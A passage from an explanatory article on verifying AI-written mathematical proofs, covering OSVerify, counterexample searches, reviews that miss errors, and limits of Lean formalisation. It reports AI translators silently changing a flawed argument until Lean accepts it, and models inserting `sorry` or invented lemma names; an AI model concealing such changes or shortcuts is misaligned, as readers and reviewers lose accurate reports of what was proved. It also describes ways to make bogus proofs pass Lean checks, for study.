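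2. Another call of the model takes a single proposed error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. It repeats this judgement, usually 16 times.
3. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" votes for any one error reaches a chosen threshold.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding it. They used weak models as checkers so that the problems would be beyond the checkers' own ability. One of their datasets contains 94 solutions to the 20 problems in First Proof's first two batches, 59 of them flawed. To compare methods, they set each one's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of the correct solutions.

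| Method, with the open model gpt-oss-120b | Flawed First Proof solutions rejected |
|---|---|
| Majority-style vote on the whole proof, 16 votes | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second model | 62.3% |

Those thresholds were chosen using the test data, which makes every method look a little better than it would in use. For a fairer test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold on one group of competition solutions and applied it to another. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting rejected none of either.

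The work a checker saves depends on how many of the proofs are correct. Suppose one in ten is. Without a checker, an expert reads ten proofs for each correct one. With the rates above, that falls to about seven with voting and about five with OSVerify. Four of those five would still be wrong, so a pass from OSVerify can help an expert choose which proofs to read, but it isn't enough to trust a proof. Checkers built on stronger models should do better, but nobody has published the same measurement for them.

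The second stage also works with other ways of finding errors. When Nie and colleagues added it to the block method on Hard2Verify, the combined method rejected 94.4% of flawed solutions, up from 89.6%, at the same 5% limit.

### Looking for counterexamples

A counterexample is the most convincing objection a checker can make, because you can verify it without trusting the model that found it. Tim Gehrunger describes a large search for counterexamples in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a group blog by mathematicians. He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from research papers and look for explicit counterexamples, which they then verified and sorted by severity.

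| Worst finding in the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly two thirds of the older papers had at least a literal gap in a main theorem, so human authors often leave out conditions, mostly harmlessly. The count in the last row fell from 39 papers to 2, when the earlier rate would have given about 8. Gehrunger thinks authors have started to run AI checks before posting. He also suggests that newer papers are partly written by AI, and that models may be worse at detecting errors in AI-written arguments. Either explanation would fit the figures.

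This method suits false invented lemmas, like the one about cuts in a rectangle. It can't detect a lemma that is true but unproved, such as the claim about valuated matroids in submission 8A. The search covered only main theorems, so it would have missed false lemmas in proofs of true theorems. You would have to run it on every lemma to catch those.

### Twelve reviews that missed the same error

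*On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, October 2026) proves a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for over 50 years. AI models produced the proof, and the mathematicians checked and rewrote it. Before that, Zhuoni Chi had run twelve independent reviews of a draft with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake.

Shurui Liu then ran OSVerify on the draft with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. It found a false claim that affected three places and suggested a fix. The claim was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. This would be natural if the curve's equation had rational coefficients, but over the p-adic numbers it doesn't have to, so the error looks like a dropped hypothesis. After the repair, OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

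If each of the twelve reviews had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 7% of the time. At 50%, the chance would be 1 in 4,096. Either each review had very little chance of finding this error, or the reviews tended to miss the same kinds of errors. In both cases, the twelfth approval added almost no evidence beyond the first that the proof was correct.

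Something similar happened with an AI-assisted proof of a 2022 conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. Liu reports that OSVerify found a major error in the draft after another AI review. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by OpenAI's models found no errors. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the repaired proof.

OSVerify, this time with GPT-6 Astra, also found the mistakes in the eleven OpenAI preprints. These cases don't show how often OSVerify misses an error or raises a false alarm on research papers, because Nie and colleagues report only what it found. Liu chose which cases to present and is an author of the OSVerify paper, the notes that describe these cases, and the Manin paper. The twelve reviews may also have had much less computing time than OSVerify.

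In controlled tests, repeating a check helped more when the question was narrow. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes on whole First Proof solutions from 16 to 64, the share of flawed solutions rejected stayed at 35.6%. With no false rejections allowed, going from 10 to 30 votes on each proposed error raised OSVerify's rejection rate on First Proof from 38.7% to 56.5%. In Barkallah and colleagues' test, repeating the plain review barely changed its recall, while repeating the block check raised recall from 66% to 71%. More votes average out a model's random lapses, but they don't help if the model never generates the right objection.

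Using models from different companies probably helps somewhat, but the twelve reviews included some by models from two companies. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, describes a sensible way to use several models in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

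### Comparing a theorem's conditions with the proof

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest a further check that would have caught three of the four proofs their phrase search missed: take each named theorem and compare its conditions with the situation in the proof. They didn't build or test it. You can do it by hand, or ask a model to do it and then spot-check the result:

1. List every outside result that the proof uses, including those it doesn't name.
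2. Find a full statement of each result and copy out all its conditions.
3. Next to each condition, write the sentence of the proof that establishes it. If there isn't one, write "missing".
4. Try to prove each missing condition. If you can't, look for an example that satisfies everything the proof did establish but not the conclusion.
5. If a load-bearing claim has no source, look for a proof or a counterexample, starting with small and extreme cases.

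Asking for quotations in steps 2 and 3 is better than asking whether a theorem applies, because you can check a quotation in a minute. The weak point is step 1, where a reader could leave a false rule off the list by mistaking it for ordinary algebra. The fourth proof that the phrase search missed used such a rule without naming any theorem.

Here is a short proof to try it on, written for this purpose.

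> **Claim.** The equation cos x = x has exactly one real solution.
>
> **Proof.** By the mean value theorem, |cos x − cos y| = |sin c|·|x − y| for some c between x and y, so |cos x − cos y| ≤ |x − y|. Cosine is therefore a contraction of the real line, which is complete. By the contraction mapping theorem, it has exactly one fixed point.

"Complete" means the space has no missing limit points. A fixed point of cosine is an x with cos x = x. The proof has no suspicious phrase, both theorems are real, and the claim is true.

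| Theorem | Condition | Where the proof establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value theorem | The function is differentiable | Missing, but obvious for cosine |
| Contraction mapping theorem | The space is non-empty and complete | "the real line, which is complete" |
| Contraction mapping theorem | The function maps the space into itself | Missing, but obvious |
| Contraction mapping theorem | For some constant k < 1, \|f(x) − f(y)\| ≤ k\|x − y\| for all x and y | Missing; the proof only gives k = 1 |

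The last row is the problem. The function f(x) = x + 1 has every property that the proof established for cosine, but it has no fixed point. Replacing ≤ with < for different x and y wouldn't help, because f(x) = √(x² + 1) satisfies the strict inequality and is always greater than x. You also can't fix the proof by adding the missing condition, because cosine doesn't satisfy it on the whole real line. The slope of cosine approaches −1 as x approaches π/2, so no k below 1 works.

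Using a smaller space repairs the proof. Any solution of cos x = x is a value of cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1. Cosine maps that interval into itself, and the interval is complete because it includes its endpoints. On it, |sin c| is at most sin 1, about 0.84. The theorem now applies with k = sin 1, and the only solution is x ≈ 0.739.

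## Does a computer-checked proof remove the problem?

A complete Lean proof can't contain an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis, unless Lean itself has a bug. But the guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean. That statement may differ from the one its author meant to prove, and a prose proof released alongside it may use a different, incorrect argument.

### A theorem that needs its hypotheses as inputs

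In Lean, a theorem works like a function whose inputs include proofs of its hypotheses. To use Mathlib's dominated convergence theorem, you must supply a bounding function and proofs of its four hypotheses, and a proof that only cites the theorem by name doesn't compile.

Take again the functions fₙ that equal n between 0 and 1/n and 0 elsewhere, whose integrals stay at 1. This Lean code tries to prove that the integrals tend to 0, using g(x) = 1/x:

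```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory Filter Topology Set

noncomputable def f (n : ℕ) (x : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  if 0 < x ∧ x < 1 / n then n else 0

example : Tendsto (fun n => ∫ x in Icc (0:ℝ) 1, f n x) atTop
    (𝓝 (∫ x in Icc (0:ℝ) 1, (0:ℝ))) := by
  refine tendsto_integral_of_dominated_convergence
    (fun x : ℝ => 1 / x) ?_ ?_ ?_ ?_
```

The part after `example` is the claim that the integrals of fₙ from 0 to 1 tend to the integral of 0. The last two lines apply the theorem, and each `?_` leaves a goal that you still have to prove. The table shows which goals are true for this g and for a simpler one.

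| Goal | g(x) = 1/x | g(x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each fₙ is measurable | True | True |
| g has a finite integral | False | True |
| \|fₙ(x)\| ≤ g(x) for every n and almost every x | True | False from n = 2 |
| fₙ(x) → 0 for almost every x | True | True |

No g makes both middle rows true, so nobody can finish this proof. For rectangles of height √n, Lean accepts the exchange once you prove the four goals with g(x) = 1/√x.

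### How an invented lemma shows up

| What the author writes | What happens |
|---|---|
| The name of a lemma that doesn't exist | Lean reports an unknown name |
| A real statement with an incomplete proof | Lean reports unsolved goals |
| `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof | Lean continues, but warns that the declaration uses `sorry` |
| `axiom`, which declares the lemma true | Lean gives no warning, but the command `#print axioms` lists it |

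The last row is the easiest to miss. Ordinary Mathlib proofs use at most three standard axioms, so a reader who runs the command will notice an extra one.

Models do try these shortcuts. Pu and colleagues sort failed proofs on *MA-ProofBench*, their test of analysis in Lean, into four types: Mathlib hallucinations, type errors, incomplete proofs and syntax errors. The hallucinations include theorem names that models made up by following Mathlib's naming conventions. The incomplete proofs include ones where a model inserted `sorry` to skip a large logical step. In a sample of failures by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, these two types together accounted for 80 errors at undergraduate level and 78 at doctoral level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 80 incomplete proofs at doctoral level.

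Lean caught every error in these counts. The counts include misnamed real theorems and proofs where an automatic tool failed, as well as invented lemmas, so they aren't rates of invented lemmas.

Someone who wants to cheat has more options. In a discussion among Lean users (Lean Zulip, 2025), Violeta Hernández recalled a proposed blockchain for verified proofs, which the community immediately found many ways to fool. One defence is Comparator, a program that checks whether a submitted file proves a trusted copy of the statement using only permitted axioms. Lean itself can also be at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the theorem show as checked.

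### A correct proof of the wrong statement

An author can also move an unproved lemma into the theorem's own hypotheses. Lean then gives no warning and lists no extra axiom, because the theorem is now "if the lemma holds, then the result holds". If the lemma is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't prove the result.

The rectangles give a short example. Lean will accept a proof of this statement:

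> If g has a finite integral and is at least as large as every fₙ, then the integrals of fₙ tend to 0.

The statement is true only because no such g exists, so you could also prove it with 7 in place of 0. One way to catch contradictory hypotheses is to ask for an example that satisfies all of them.

A missing hypothesis usually does less harm in a formal statement than in prose. It makes the theorem stronger, and if the stronger version is false, nobody can prove it. The exception is a theorem that something exists, because dropping a condition on the object makes the theorem weaker. For example, "Some continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, has no largest value" is false. If the words "endpoints included" are dropped, the statement can be proved with f(x) = x, which has no largest value on the interval without its endpoints. Every counterexample is a theorem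 of this kind, so a missing condition can make a famous conjecture look easier to refute than it is. According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are counterexamples.

Definitions can also hide a dropped hypothesis. Mathlib defines the integral of any non-integrable function to be 0, so "the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 is 0" has a valid Lean proof. Someone who reads that as ordinary mathematics overlooks the hypothesis that the function is integrable.

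Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, construct an example with whole numbers. Let m be the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(m + 1). No such m exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But Mathlib's `sInf`, which finds the least element of a set, returns 0 for an empty set. In Lean, m is therefore 0 and r is 1, and an AI translator can "prove" identities about a number that the original text leaves undefined.

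They then show that no program can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists. This problem is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. So no AI system can always tell whether a text has a faithful translation.

That result is correct, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real papers, and a translator doesn't have to decide every case. Mathlib's `Nat.find` also returns the least natural number with a given property, but only if you supply a proof that one exists. If no such number exists, a proof that uses `Nat.find` is left with an unfinished goal, as it would be with any other dropped hypothesis.

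Bad translations have happened on a large scale, though. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported success on 56% of the target statements in one book, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book and couldn't find a single accurate translation. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

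Later efforts went much better. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that a swarm of agents wrote in 11 days in the summer of 2026. The experts were also satisfied with four large translations by the startup Axiom Math.

Expert review of the statements is slower but more reliable than compiling them. For *MA-ProofBench*, Pu and colleagues had three more experts translate each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and kept the statement only if at least two approved it.

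### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that, with a suitable outside force, a smooth flow can stop being smooth after a finite time. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a Lean proof along with the prose one. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found they differ in at least two places.

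One is a lemma about the equation Nφ = F on a square whose opposite sides are joined, where N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂ is a derivative in a fixed direction. To bound φ and its first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker.

You can check the paper's version by hand. Write F as a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k = (a, b). Solving the equation divides each wave's coefficient by (√2 − 1)a + b, up to a constant. This divisor can be small, but

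((√2 − 1)a + b)(b − a − √2a) = b² − 2ab − a²,

which is a nonzero whole number unless a = b = 0. The divisor is therefore at least a constant times 1/|k|, and dividing by it costs at most one factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of φ costs another |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. Roughly r frequencies have size close to r, so the total behaves like Σ1/r² and converges. The paper's bound is right, and the Lean proof simply uses a more wasteful estimate.

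The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. The paper and the Lean proof both bound an integral containing the pressure difference. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the velocity difference in a large region, and it holds at almost every time. Lean's bound also depends on how fast that difference varies in space, and it holds at every time.

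The paper and the Lean proof also use different arguments. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity, on the function space L^(3/2). The Lean proof needs only the easier case of L², along with a Sobolev inequality. If the paper had misapplied the theorem, checking the Lean proof wouldn't have revealed the error, because the Lean proof never uses that theorem.

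Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't show OpenAI's prose proof to be correct, though they don't claim the prose proof is wrong. They attribute the mismatch to how an AI translator works. It keeps revising its Lean code, using the prose as a guide, until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. If the prose contains an error, the translator can succeed only by departing from the prose.

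They demonstrate this with a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong version factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, but a reader could not tell from this that the original was wrong.

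A model can also help find such changes. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in a little over three minutes when given the step in question. Bastounis and colleagues took much longer to confirm them by hand.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply to these two points. Critics also dispute whether it proved the right theorem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole in the official wording, which allows a counterexample to include an outside force. Liu describes that version as much easier and less interesting. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this dispute, since it is about which statement matters.

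In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. They hadn't released the numerical part when Liu wrote, so readers couldn't rerun the whole argument.

### If the statement is right, the theorem is proved

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and the best reply to them starts from there. If the formal statement matches the intended one, an invented lemma in the prose doesn't matter, because the Lean proof doesn't rely on the prose. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each one an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. A Lean proof comes close to meeting this definition, which mathematicians' papers have never done.

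A Lean proof also leaves much less to read. The model formalised every argument for the ten problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader can check the translation by comparing twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release names each Lean theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Checking is even easier for OpenAI's October theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a misleading formalisation.

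"No confidence" is too pessimistic as a general rule, even for the prose. A translator that follows a paper lemma by lemma gets stuck where the paper is wrong, and a good one reports it. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes a gap found in the same way. The problem arises when the translator repairs or replaces an argument without reporting it.

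So the answer depends on what the reader wants from the proof. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the prose, but someone who wants to reuse its bound with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean proof, which is of a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues also care about understanding, because mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly for its ideas, and a faulty explanation attached to a correct computer-checked proof could teach them the wrong ones.

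### How much AI mathematics has a Lean proof

There seems to be no count for AI mathematics as a whole. For OpenAI's October release, published figures range from 22% to 42%:

- Leech and colleagues give 42% of the 372 results, or about 156.
- Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%.
- Quanta Magazine says about a third, without stating the denominator.

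The first two figures can both be right, because there are nearly two manuscripts per result and most of the formalised results may have one checked manuscript each. The share may have risen since, because OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Until someone does, a reader knows that the Lean theorem is true but not whether it solves the advertised problem. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without Lean proofs.

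The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied even more on Lean. Liu reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, released it as about 17 million lines of code with a short explanatory note and no conventional paper. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib can express this in a few lines, so a specialist can check the statement quickly. The release contains hardly any prose argument that could hide an invented lemma, but it also gives mathematicians little to learn from.

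Most readers of AI proofs will have one of three situations in front of them:

| What comes with the prose proof | What you can rely on | What you still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof of the main theorem | The formal statement | Whether it matches the theorem in the paper, and any lemma you want to reuse |
| Lean proofs of the main theorem and each lemma | The formal version of each | Whether each one matches the paper |
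| No Lean proof | Whatever people or AI checkers have already confirmed | Every load-bearing step |

In the last case, a reader may have to check more than the paper itself. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed at the time, so a careful reader has three papers to check. In Lean, each of those two results would need its own proof or would remain visible as a hypothesis, an axiom or a `sorry`.
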